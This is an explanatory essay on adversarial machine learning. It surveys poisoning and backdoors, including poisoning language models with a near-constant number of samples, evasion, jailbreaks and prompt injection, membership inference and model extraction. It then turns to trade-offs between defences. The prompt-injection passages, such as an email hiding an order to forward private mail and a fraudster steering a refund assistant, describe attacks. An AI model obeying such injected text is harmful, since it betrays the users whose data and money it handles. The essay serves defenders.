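# Choosing which attacks to defend against when securing AI systems

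## How learned systems are attacked and how a defender describes an attacker

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Spam filters, face-recognition services and the large language models behind chatbots are all learned systems. Their dependence on data exposes them to attacks beyond those that exploit the usual software flaws. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and of defences against them.

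In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) sort attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They deliberately do not cover how an organisation should decide what to do about these attacks. That decision is hard because no team can resist every attack equally well. One likely reason is that most of the defences in the catalogue work only partly, and many reduce accuracy.

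### Attacks during training

Poisoning is tampering with training data to change what a model learns. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to an early target, Google's Gmail spam filter, to try to teach it to let their later malicious mail through. They could try this because the filter kept learning from the mail it received. Crude poisoning makes a model worse at everything, and the operator usually notices the drop in measured accuracy. Poisoning aimed at a few chosen inputs is harder to catch because the model performs normally on everything else.

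A backdoor is hidden behaviour, usually the result of poisoning, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In the first published case, from 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and relabelled them as a class of their choosing. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. A backdoor attacker must plant the behaviour and later present the trigger.

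Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of malicious documents needed to poison a language model stayed nearly the same as the model and its training data grew. Researchers had long assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The experiments covered models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (fragments of words). The largest dataset was more than forty times the size of the smallest, so the share of poisoned data required fell steeply as the models grew. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that adapts a model to a task. Collecting more data therefore gives a developer little protection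 by dilution.

### Attacks on a system in use

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input at the time of use so that the model gets it wrong. Researchers have made a classifier misidentify road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. An attacker with access to the model's internals can calculate which small changes to an image will most increase the model's error. An attacker who can only submit inputs and read the answers has to search for those changes, but Vassilev and colleagues report that recent search methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

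Criminals may need neither technique. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks and claim unemployment benefits, by people who wore masks, used deepfakes or showed pictures of someone else. Researchers also examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 evasive ones made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring. A defence built only against carefully calculated changes is poorly suited to these attackers.

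A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model produce output its developer has forbidden, for instance by asking it to play a character who has no rules. Prompt injection is text from an attacker, often hidden in a document, web page or email, that a model reads and treats as instructions. For example, an attacker might hide a line in an email that instructs the recipient's email assistant to forward private correspondence to a stranger. Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives instructions and data as one run of text, with no reliable boundary between them.

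The victim differs too. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas a hidden injection often harms a user who did nothing more than ask for a summary of the inbox. (Usage varies: Vassilev and colleagues also speak of "direct" prompt injection when the user supplies the text, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, treat jailbreaking as one possible goal of prompt injection.)

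### Attacks through queries

Some attackers want to get information from a model without changing its behaviour. In membership inference, the attacker uses the model's behaviour to work out whether a given record was in its training data. If that data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. The simplest method works because training lowers a model's error on its training examples. The attacker submits the record, measures the error and guesses that the record was in the training data if the error is below a threshold, such as the average error on training examples.

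Model extraction is copying a model's abilities by querying it and training another model on the answers. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) gives theft and reconnaissance as the two main incentives. A thief wants a competitive substitute, while an attacker doing reconnaissance wants a replica on which to prepare further attacks. For example, researchers trained a replica of the model in Proofpoint's email protection and used what they learned from it to get past the real one. Attackers try to use few queries, to save money and avoid notice.

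Attacks can also be sorted by where they enter the system, rather than by stage. OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a guide from an open community of security practitioners, groups evasion, prompt injection and the copying of models through queries as threats that arrive as input, separate from threats to the development environment and to the running infrastructure. This grouping helps a defender decide where to put a control, but an attack's stage and purpose are more useful for working out which attacks will get past it.

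### What a threat model contains

A threat model states who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can do. In practice, it describes the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget.

Computer security has long divided attackers' goals into learning something secret, making the system give wrong results, and stopping it working for others. For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, which means using a model for purposes its owner has tried to block. An attacker's knowledge ranges from "white-box", where the attacker knows the model's design and internals, to "black-box", where the attacker knows almost nothing, with "grey-box" for everything between. Access covers what the attacker can influence (training data, inputs, documents that the model will later read) and what the system returns. Budget is the number of queries, the amount of poisoned data,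 the size of the permitted alteration, or time and money.

*SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), an early survey of the field, starts from the principle that a system's security is measured against the attacker goals and capabilities it is designed to withstand. Until someone specifies these, the word "secure" has no meaning. The survey gives the example of a network intrusion detector. An insider may have a copy of the detection model, while an eavesdropper sees only the traffic, so the same detector can be safe from the eavesdropper but not from the insider. Likewise, a spam filter that stops a sender who gets one try may fail against a sender who can test a thousand variants on their own account.

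The coarse labels can mislead. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that shares the earlier survey's short title (it stands for "systematization of knowledge"), considers services that return an explanation along with each answer. Some explanations reveal how the output would shift if the input changed slightly, which can help an attacker far more than a bare label does. "Black-box" understates what such an attacker gets, and "white-box" wrongly implies possession of the model. The review therefore writes an attack setting as a list:

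T = ⟨G, K_M, O, A_E, K_D, Q⟩

Here G is the attacker's goal, K_M is knowledge of the model, O is the output the service returns, A_E is how the attacker obtains explanations, K_D is side data and other background knowledge, and Q is the number of queries and the attacker's freedom to adapt them. Two attacks are comparable only if they match on the entries that matter to their goal.

Researchers often ignore this condition. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) found established threat models for evasion but none for model stealing, where published assumptions vary greatly. Naming a threat model is also not enough if the tester uses only part of it. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) tested defences meant to spoil copies of a model, such as small changes to the model's outputs. The same defence looked effective or ineffective depending on how the attacker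 used the budget and which parts of the output the provider exposed.

An adaptive attacker learns what the defence is and changes method or target in response. Vassilev and colleagues recount how Tramèr and colleagues got past 13 existing defences against evasion with attacks designed to adapt to them. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) surveys risks to models that predict how an environment will change. It holds that a study that tries one fixed alteration against one fixed defence cannot support a claim about an attacker who knows the defence or can keep trying.

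### How testers measure attacks and defences

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs a model still gets right under a specified attack. For a classifier f, a set of n test inputs x with correct answers y, and a set Δ of permitted alterations δ, one can write it as:

robust accuracy = (number of inputs for which f(x + δ) = y for every δ in Δ) / n

Suppose a model classifies 950 of 1,000 unaltered images correctly, and an attacker can alter 350 of those so that the model misclassifies them. Its ordinary accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 60%. Testers can rarely try every alteration in Δ, so they run the strongest attack they have. The robust accuracy they measure is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and a stronger attack may produce a lower figure.

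Attack success rate, the usual measure for jailbreaks and prompt injection, is the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its goal. It is easy to misread because attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a success rate of 1%, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The rate also does not measure how serious a success is. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that a jailbreak that yields unsafe text is not equivalent to an agent sending an unauthorised email, and that an evaluation should specify the asset at stake, the attacker's goal and what counts as success.

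False positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that a defence wrongly blocks or flags. A filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero but a false positive rate of 100%, so neither number means much without the other. Even a 2% false positive rate would turn away or delay 100 customers a day at a business that receives 5,000 genuine messages daily.

### A shop's assistant and its attackers

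An online shop might use an assistant, built on a language model, that reads customer email, looks up orders and issues refunds without staff approving each one. The assistant can see every customer's address and order history. The shop occasionally fine-tunes the model on past correspondence. A separate image classifier checks the photographs customers send as proof of damage.

| Attacker | What they want | Likely attack | Access they need |
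|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest customer | A refund for goods that arrived intact | Evasion, with a doctored photograph | Their own order |
| Outside fraudster | Refunds on other people's orders, paid to the fraudster | Prompt injection | An email address |
| Data thief | Other customers' names, addresses and purchases | Prompt injection | An email address |
| Prankster | Offensive text under the shop's name | Jailbreak | An email address |
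| Patient fraud ring | A phrase that always wins a refund | Poisoning that plants a backdoor | Correspondence that later enters the training data |
| Snoop | Proof that a certain person wrote about a sensitive purchase | Membership inference | Queries, and a copy or good guess of the message |
| Rival firm | A cheap copy of the assistant | Model extraction | A large number of queries |

Each row is the beginning of a threat model. For the outside fraudster, the rest might be that they know software answers the mail and roughly how it replies, can send any text but see only the replies, and can keep sending until somebody at the shop notices. The fraudster has no permission to issue refunds and never touches the refund system, but uses text to steer the assistant, which does have permission. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use the security term "confused deputy" for this pattern, in which a program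 uses its legitimate authority for someone else's purpose, and they consider it the most dangerous pattern in systems that act through tools.

### Why the shop has to choose

One obstacle to the shop installing a defence against every attack in the table is that a defence can directly change the risk from attacks it wasn't meant to address. Sometimes this helps, as when hindering model extraction also deprives attackers of the replica they would have used to prepare an evasion attack. But it can also do harm. Developers can remove toxic material from training data so that a model never acquires certain harmful abilities, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that this may make the model worse at detecting harmful content. For example, an assistant that saw no scam letters in training might be easier to scam.

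Even defences that do not interfere with one another add errors, delay and expense, and the defender can accept only a limited total of these. Adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacked inputs to learn to resist them, usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and takes extra computation. Privacy protections applied during training can also lower accuracy. Every filter on the shop's inbox delays some honest customers, and the shop can accept annoying only a limited number of them across all its filters.

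Attackers can also switch methods. *SHERLOC* (2026), a study of how to infer an attacker's characteristics from their attacks, observes that many defences assume a fixed opponent, while real opponents' knowledge, capabilities and aims change or are unknown. A fraudster whose hidden instructions stop working can instead order something and use a doctored photograph to get a refund. The shop would then record far fewer successful injections, but fraud might not fall at all.

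These conflicts need different evidence and different remedies. A laboratory can detect a side effect by running the same photograph attack with and without the new injection defence and comparing the results. That comparison will not reveal attackers who change course, because the photograph check is as strong as before and only the number of fraudsters attacking it has grown. More money would pay for faster hardware and more staff to review refunds, which would ease the competition between defences, but it would not by itself make up for what a model failed to learn from a cleaned dataset.

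## When resisting one kind of altered input weakens resistance to another

Defending a system against one attack can change how well it resists others. These side effects are best understood for evasion attacks that alter images in different ways. An attacker can change every pixel slightly, change a few pixels a lot, or rotate the picture, and a classifier that has learned to resist one of these is sometimes easier to fool with another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that on one simple task, no classifier can do better than guessing when its accuracy is averaged over two particular attacks. They also measured a milder trade-off in neural networks trained on real images. Researchers have since reduced this trade-off with better training but have not removed it.

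### How to measure a small alteration

A perturbation set S is the collection of alterations that an attacker may choose from. Researchers usually define it with a norm, which measures the size of an alteration, and a limit on that size. Under the ℓ∞ ("l-infinity") norm, the size is the largest change to any single feature, such as the brightness of one pixel. Under the ℓ1 norm, it is the sum of the changes to all features, ignoring their signs.

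Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1. Changing every pixel by 0.01 has size 0.01 under the ℓ∞ norm and size 100 under the ℓ1 norm, while turning one black pixel white has size 1 under both. A tight ℓ∞ limit therefore allows a tiny change to every pixel, while a tight ℓ1 limit allows a large change to a few. The ℓ2 norm, which is straight-line distance, falls between the two.

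Adversarial training normally uses one perturbation set. At each step, the software searches the set for the alteration that most increases the model's error on a training image, then adjusts the model to reduce that error. This procedure does not directly reward resistance to alterations outside the set.

### Average risk and worst-case risk

For a single set, the adversarial risk R(f; S) of a classifier f is its error rate under attack, or 100% minus its robust accuracy. With several sets, S₁ to Sₙ, there are two ways to combine the risks:

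average risk = [R(f; S₁) + … + R(f; Sₙ)] / n

worst-case risk = R(f; S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ)

The symbol ∪ means "union", meaning that the attacker may use any alteration from any of the sets on each input. If faint noise defeats a model on 20 of 100 images and rotation defeats it on a different 20, the average risk is 20% and the worst-case risk is 40%. The worst-case figure is the right one for security, because an attacker will use whichever method works on each image. The average is still useful for showing how much increasing resistance to one attack weakens resistance to another.

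Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy can differ widely. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) tested six deliberate attacks on a model built to withstand natural damage to images, such as blur. The model's average accuracy was 42.7%, but its worst-case accuracy was zero because one of the attacks succeeded on every image. Labels don't always make clear which figure a paper reports. *Generalist++* (2025), for example, uses "union" robustness to mean the average of the accuracies under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, which can hide a failure against one of them.

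### A task on which no classifier resists both attacks

Tramèr and Boneh's proof uses an artificial task with two equally likely labels, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. Thousands of weak features together can predict the label well, even though each one alone is barely better than chance.

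Suppose a strong feature is right 95% of the time and there are 10,000 weak features with η = 0.02. The sum of the weak features has mean 200y and standard deviation 100, so its sign matches the label more often, 97.7% of the time.

One attacker can make changes of ℓ∞ size up to 2η, which is 0.04 here, and another can make changes of ℓ1 size up to 2. Reversing the evidence from the weak features requires shifting each by 0.04, a change of ℓ∞ size 0.04 but ℓ1 size 400. Reversing the strong feature requires moving it between +1 and −1, a change of size 2 under either norm. The ℓ∞ attacker can therefore reverse the weak features but not the strong one, while the ℓ1 attacker can reverse the strong feature but barely affect the weak ones.

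The table gives the error rates of four classifiers on this task.

| What the classifier uses | No attack | ℓ∞ noise of 0.04 | ℓ1 noise of 2 | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the strong feature | 5% | 5% | 100% | 52.5% |
| Only the sum of the weak features | 2.3% | 97.7% | 2.4% | 50.1% |
| Both, weighted by how informative they are | 0.8% | about 90% | about 10% | just over 50% |
| Nothing (it always answers +1) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

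The classifier that uses all the evidence is the best of the four when nobody attacks, but it gains nothing on average under attack. Tramèr and Boneh show in Theorem 1 that no classifier can have an average risk below 1/2 for these two perturbation sets. The worst-case risk is never lower than the average, so it is also at least 1/2.

The proof relies on the two attackers being able to make inputs with opposite labels look the same. Suppose the true label is +1 and the ℓ∞ attacker reverses the weak features. The strong feature still points towards +1, but the weak features now point towards −1. The same pattern appears when the true label is −1 and the ℓ1 attacker reverses the strong feature. Because the altered inputs follow exactly the same distribution in both cases, no answer can be right for both labels.

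Let a be the probability that the classifier outputs +1 when the strong feature points towards +1 and the weak features towards −1, and let b be the probability that it outputs +1 in the opposite case. Its accuracy is ½(1 + a − b) under the ℓ∞ attack and ½(1 + b − a) under the ℓ1 attack. These add up to 1, so the two error rates average 50%, or more if the attackers have better alterations available.

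Tramèr and Boneh call two types of perturbation mutually exclusive on a task if no model has an average risk below 1/|C|, where |C| is the number of labels. With two labels, this means that no model does better than always giving the same answer.

The result depends on how much the attackers may change the input. Tramèr and Boneh describe a variant in which the strong feature is right 97.7% of the time, the ℓ∞ limit is 1.5η instead of 2η, and the ℓ1 limit is 3. In this variant, a classifier can keep its worst-case risk to 35% or less by using only the sign of the strong feature, which caps the damage an attacker can do by changing that feature. They also caution that their artificial data is much simpler than real data. The theorem shows that a total conflict can exist whatever the training method, but it does not show that such a conflict exists in photographs.

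### Rotations and mixed attacks

Small rotations and shifts leave a picture's meaning unchanged, but they alter many pixels by large amounts, so they fall outside the usual norm limits. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) showed in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that these changes fool leading image classifiers. Such attacks need little expertise, since a customer who wants a refund can just tilt the phone. These attacks are also hard to test for because methods that follow the model's gradient (the direction in which a small change most increases the error) do not reliably find the worst rotation. Tramèr and Boneh's tests therefore tried the small rotations and shifts one by one.

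Tramèr and Boneh arranged the features of their artificial task in a grid, like pixels, to study how resistance to rotations and shifts conflicts with resistance to ℓ∞ noise. A rotation or shift can move the strong feature to any of N positions, where it is hard to find among the weak ones. A classifier can resist this by ignoring all N positions and adding up the remaining weak features, but it then fails under ℓ∞ noise. A classifier that relies on the strong feature resists the noise but fails under rotations and shifts. Any classifier's average risk across the two attacks is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

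For shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, N is 49. With at least 200 weak features and η scaled to match, Tramèr and Boneh found that one specialist classifier errs on less than 10% of inputs under noise, and another on less than 10% under rotation. They estimated numerically that any single classifier has an average error rate of at least about 42.5% across the two attacks, which is nearly as bad as guessing.

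An attacker can also split the budget between two methods on the same image. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise gives the attacker no advantage against a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features. The mixture shifts the weighted sum by a weighted average of the shifts each kind of noise would cause with the full budget, and that average cannot exceed the larger shift.

Mixing noise with rotation is different because, once an attacker has moved the strong feature to the most harmful nearby position, more rotation achieves nothing and the rest of the budget is better used on noise. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, under mild conditions on the weights, this mixture is strictly stronger against linear classifiers than a free choice of either attack alone.

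Nonlinear classifiers can also be vulnerable to mixed noise. The classifier that kept its worst-case risk to 35% fails against an attacker who uses two-thirds of the ℓ∞ budget and one-third of the ℓ1 budget. This attacker can move the average of every weak feature to zero and set the strong feature itself to zero. The altered input then contains no information about the label, so every classifier errs half the time.

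*A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) reports that image classifier defences designed for ℓ∞ noise failed when the attacker rotated or shifted an image and then added imperceptible noise. Testing a defence against each attack separately therefore does not show whether it can withstand both combined.

### Experiments on digits and photographs

Tramèr and Boneh looked for this conflict in neural networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They first trained a separate model against each attack, then trained joint models against several attacks at once. The "avg" strategy for joint training uses altered versions of each image from all the attacks, while the "max" strategy uses only the version that most increases the model's error.

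If the defenses did not conflict, one model could match every specialist, and its worst-case accuracy could be as high as the weakest specialist's accuracy. The table compares this ceiling with the "max" strategy's results. The last column gives accuracy when the attacker can also mix the two methods.

| Images and attacks | Ceiling | Joint model, worst case | Joint model, mixed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
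| MNIST, ℓ∞ noise and rotation | 91.4% | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR10, ℓ∞ noise and rotation | 71.0% | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise | 66.2% | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Joint training was clearly worthwhile. On CIFAR10, the ℓ∞ specialist's worst-case accuracy was 16.4%, under ℓ1 noise, compared with 61.1% for the joint model. But models trained to resist several attacks usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the specialists. The results for mixed attacks also matched the theory, and the effect was much larger when the attacks included rotation.

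Training one model to resist ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 noise together failed strikingly on MNIST, the easier dataset. Models trained against only one of these types reached 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8% accuracy, respectively, against that type. The best model trained against all three had a worst-case accuracy of 52.4%.

Part of the reason was gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to attackers but the model remains easy to fool in other ways. The networks had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold of about 0.3. Most pixels in MNIST are fully black or fully white, so ℓ∞ noise of at most 0.3 could not push a black pixel over the threshold. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can push a few pixels well past it, but the gradient below the threshold is nearly zero, so a gradient-based attack cannot identify which pixels to change.

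A gradient-following attack made the ℓ∞ specialist look far more robust to ℓ2 perturbations than it was. The specialist classified 78.1% of images correctly under that attack, but 14.0% under an ℓ2 attack that used only the model's answers. Joint training also used gradient-following attacks, so the jointly trained model learned to defeat those attacks without becoming robust to the perturbation sets they were supposed to represent.

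### How much of the conflict comes from training

The MNIST failure shows that a measured conflict can be partly an artefact of the training method. CIFAR10 offers another sign. Rotating those images leaves black pixels at the edges, so a simple rule could send images with black edges to the rotation specialist and all others to the ℓ∞ specialist. Tramèr and Boneh point out that this rule would achieve the best possible average risk, yet their "avg" model did not learn it. (An attacker who mixes rotation with noise might well defeat the rule.)

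Training against one attack can also help against others, depending on the pair. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on full-size photographs in 100 classes and tested five types of attack at six or seven strengths each. Training against strong elastic deformation, which bends the image, increased accuracy against strong deformation but reduced it against every other type of attack. Training against ℓ2 noise worked much better against other attacks. Compared with ℓ∞ training, it gave slightly lower accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and higher accuracy under all the others.

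Kang and colleagues also showed that the choice of attack sizes can distort such comparisons. When they deliberately chose mismatched size ranges, ℓ1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than in the full results. A test at a single size can miss a side effect, since the harm from elastic training appeared only at the larger sizes.

Jiang and Singh found that a network trained to resist ℓ∞ noise lost much of that robustness after just one pass through the data when trained further on ℓ1 noise. Their method, RAMP, adds a penalty when the model's outputs for the two altered versions of an image differ. To preserve existing robustness, the penalty applies only to images on which the model still resists the original attack. RAMP also uses helpful updates from ordinary training.

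The next table gives their comparison for networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The worst case is over ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 noise.

| Training method | Accuracy under ℓ∞ | Accuracy under ℓ1 | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks, averaged ("avg") | 40.8% | 52.1% | 40.1% |
| One attack at random each time | 40.7% | 54.0% | 40.4% |
| Strongest attack each time ("max") | 45.7% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
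| RAMP | 46.0% | 48.3% | 44.6% |

A comparable network trained only against ℓ∞ noise had an ℓ∞ accuracy of 47.4%, and RAMP's worst-case accuracy was within three points of that. RAMP narrowed the gap by giving up some accuracy under ℓ1 noise, where its accuracy was higher. Tramèr and Boneh used different attack sizes, so this gap is not directly comparable to theirs. But the network trained only against ℓ∞ noise still misclassified more than half of the images under that noise, so in this setting the difficulty of resisting even one attack accounts for far more of the error than the conflict between attacks does.

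With larger networks, RAMP reached a worst-case accuracy of 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. *S2O* (2026) reports a further gain from adding a term based on the statistics of the network's weights to Jiang and Singh's framework.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 21 attacks in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*: three kinds of norm-limited noise and 18 others, including simulated fog, snow and blur. They started with a network that resisted ℓ∞ noise, trained it briefly against one attack after another, and measured how each round changed its accuracy against the rest. Training on norm-limited noise improved accuracy against most of the other 18 attacks, but training on most of those 18 reduced accuracy against norm-limited noise. Across all pairs of attacks, the losses outweighed the gains.

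Their explanation is that each round of training moves the model's parameters too far from values that worked against earlier attacks. They derive an approximate condition under which a move Δθ is small enough not to increase the average risk:

‖Δθ‖ < 2 ‖∇R_avg‖ cos ψ / λ

Here ‖Δθ‖ is the distance moved, and ‖∇R_avg‖ is how steeply the average risk changes at the starting point. ψ is the angle between the direction that reduces the average risk and the direction that reduces the risk from the new attack, and λ measures how sharply the risk curves. Training can safely take large steps when ψ is small, but the safe step size shrinks toward zero as ψ approaches 90 degrees.

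The remedy is to switch attacks frequently instead of finishing with one before starting the next. Wang and colleagues' method chooses an attack at each step according to how much recent training on it has helped or harmed overall. On CIFAR-10, it raised average robust accuracy from 33.5% to 51.8% and slightly improved accuracy on unaltered images. Most of that gain came from training on all the attacks, since picking them at random reached 51.4% and cycling through them in a fixed order reached 51.2%.

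As Wang and colleagues added more types of attack to training, average accuracy rose, but accuracy under norm-limited noise fell slightly. Their main results are weighted averages, which do not show how many images the model classifies correctly under all 21 attacks.

Another approach is to divide the defence among several sets of parameters. In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) built a "mixture of experts", a network with several specialised versions ("experts") of some layers and a router that picks one version for each input. They trained one network against ℓ1 noise and another against ℓ∞ noise, found a path of intermediate parameter settings connecting the two, and took four experts from points along that path.

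This design gives attackers a new target, because they can alter an image so that the router sends it to an expert that is weak against that alteration. Zhang and Wang therefore excluded any candidate whose accuracy under its worst norm was more than two points below the best candidate's. Worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of the dataset, rose to 18.2%, compared with 15.9% for the best rival method. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it rose from 37.5% to 39.7%.

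Routing can remove conflicts that arise from sharing parameters, but Theorem 1 still applies because a router and its experts together form one classifier. On the artificial task, the two attackers produce identical distributions of inputs, so the router cannot tell them apart. For real images, nobody has established how much of the remaining gap is unavoidable for this reason. The steady but small gains from new training methods suggest that some of it is avoidable.

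### Attacks that were not part of the training

A defender cannot train against every alteration, so accuracy under unfamiliar attacks matters too. *Auto-ART* (2026) examines ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. Their average robust accuracy across several norms was 12.3 percentage points lower than their accuracy under ℓ∞ noise alone, and their accuracy under the worst norm was 23.5 points lower. Models trained against ℓ∞ noise were consistently weakest against ℓ1 noise, the other type of noise in Theorem 1's pair. A team that picks a model by its ℓ∞ score alone could greatly overestimate the model's robustness.

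Training on several norms helps somewhat against other kinds of attack. Jiang and Singh tested networks against six unfamiliar attacks, including fog, snow and elastic deformation. When the attacker could choose among the six, worst-case accuracy was 19.1% for the network trained only on ℓ∞ noise and 26.1% for RAMP, which trains on several norms. RAMP's average accuracy across the six attacks was 50.9%, almost twice its worst-case accuracy.

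Purification uses another model to clean each image before classification, rather than training the classifier against particular attacks. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports CIFAR-10 accuracies of 65.1% under ℓ1 noise and 73.6% under ℓ2 noise, though the defence was not designed for either. An earlier purifier, DiffPure, reached 44.3% and 60.8%. Each figure covers only one attack, so a defence's worst-case accuracy over both can be no higher than the lower of its two figures.

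### Models that ignore too much

All the attacks so far exploit over-sensitive models, which change their answer even though the meaning of the image has not changed. A model can also be over-insensitive and keep its answer when the meaning does change. For example, one extra stroke can turn a handwritten 1 into a 7, and a model that has learned to disregard small alterations may still read it as a 1. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that training a model to withstand small perturbations can make this kind of error more likely.

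*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports tests of this with human labellers. One model was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images under any alteration within a certain limit. But some alterations within that limit change what a person sees, so the model's original answer becomes wrong even though the guarantee still holds. The model agreed with human labellers on only 60% of the examples that an automated method produced to exploit this, and on 12% of those that people made by hand.

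A single norm limit cannot prevent both kinds of error, because the numerical size of a change does not reliably indicate whether it alters the meaning. If the limit is small enough to exclude every change of meaning, the model can still react to larger alterations that people would consider irrelevant. Raising the limit to cover those alterations also covers some that turn one digit into another. In a shop's damage checker, for instance, a large limit might keep a fraudster's faint noise from fooling the model but also make it overlook a real hairline crack.

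*Fundamental Tradeoffs* suggests data augmentation (adding altered copies of images to the training data) as a possible remedy for over-insensitive models. However, Engstrom and colleagues found that it gave relatively little protection against over-sensitivity to rotations and shifts. They got much better results by training on the worst alterations they could find and by combining the model's answers for several versions of each image.

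## Defences for classifiers that raise privacy or backdoor risks

A defence against evasion can change a classifier's exposure to other attacks, such as membership inference and backdoors. The best-documented case is adversarial training, which in most published tests makes it easier for an attacker to tell whether a record was in the training data. Its effect on backdoors depends on the trigger and on how the developer trains the model. Chatbots and agents have similar problems. Because nobody can test every pair of defences, researchers have looked for rules that predict these side effects.

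### Why adversarial training reveals training records

*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) gives two reasons to expect adversarial training to make membership inference easier.

Adversarial training can make it easier to tell which images a classifier was trained on, partly because robustness generalises poorly. It can only teach the model to keep its answers steady on slightly altered versions of its training images. One CIFAR10 classifier withstood attack on 96% of its training images but only 47% of test images. An attacker who has a photograph can therefore alter it slightly and check whether the model stays confident in the right answer. If it does, the photograph was probably in the training set.

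The other reason is that each training image has more influence on an adversarially trained model. Song and colleagues removed ten CIFAR10 images from the training set, retrained the model and measured how much its confidence on those images changed. They did this six times, for 60 images in all. Confidence changed more in the adversarially trained model than in the ordinary one.

Their main attack is the simple threshold test, applied to the model's confidence in the correct label instead of its error. The attacker can submit either the original record or an altered version of it. Song and colleagues set the threshold at whatever value gave the attacker the highest accuracy, so their figures describe a well-prepared attacker. A real one could estimate it by training similar models on data of their own. Half of the test records came from the training set, which means that random guessing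 is right 50% of the time. The attacker's advantage is the improvement over guessing, rescaled to run from 0% to 100%:

advantage = 2 × (attack accuracy − 50%)

### Membership inference against six defences

Song and colleagues tested three forms of adversarial training and three verifiable defences. A verifiable defence calculates a limit on the harm any permitted alteration could do, then trains the model to lower that limit. The team used images from Yale Face (portraits of 38 people under varied lighting), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR10. The verifiable defences could not handle the large network it used for CIFAR10.

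The table gives the accuracy of the most successful threshold attack on each model.

| Defence | Yale Face | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 57.1% | 57.4% |
| Standard adversarial training | 68.8% | 64.5% | 75.7% |
| Distributional adversarial training | 64.1% | 59.5% | 67.2% |
| Difference-based adversarial training | 65.6% | 58.8% | 67.1% |
| Duality-based verification | 64.5% | 50.6% | not tested |
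| Abstract interpretation | 67.1% | 50.8% | not tested |
| Interval bound propagation | 76.1% | 52.7% | not tested |

On CIFAR10, standard adversarial training increased the attacker's advantage from 14.9% to 51.3%. The largest increase was on Yale Face, where interval bound propagation raised the advantage from 11.7% to 52.1%. Adversarial training also raised attack accuracy on non-image data, from 55.4% to 60.1% for motion data from smartphones.

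Song and colleagues conclude that all six defences raise the risk, but on Fashion-MNIST the verifiable defences made the attack less accurate than it was against the undefended model. These defended models fitted their training data poorly, with at most 90% accuracy on it, so they revealed little about individual images. To check this explanation, the team trained a smaller network on a fifth of CIFAR10, which it could fit even with a verifiable defence. Attack accuracy rose from 71.5% without the defence to as much as 78.5% with it. Low attack accuracy against a defended model may therefore only mean that the model fitted its training data poorly.

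The leak grew with the amount of adversarial training. Attack accuracy was 57% when Song and colleagues used altered versions of none of the CIFAR10 training images, 67% when they used altered versions of half, 72% for three-quarters and 76% for all. Training against larger alterations also increased the leak. Attack accuracy rose from 66.5% for a model trained against changes of up to 2/255 per pixel to 75.7% for one trained against changes of up to 8/255. The attacker needs to know that limit only roughly.

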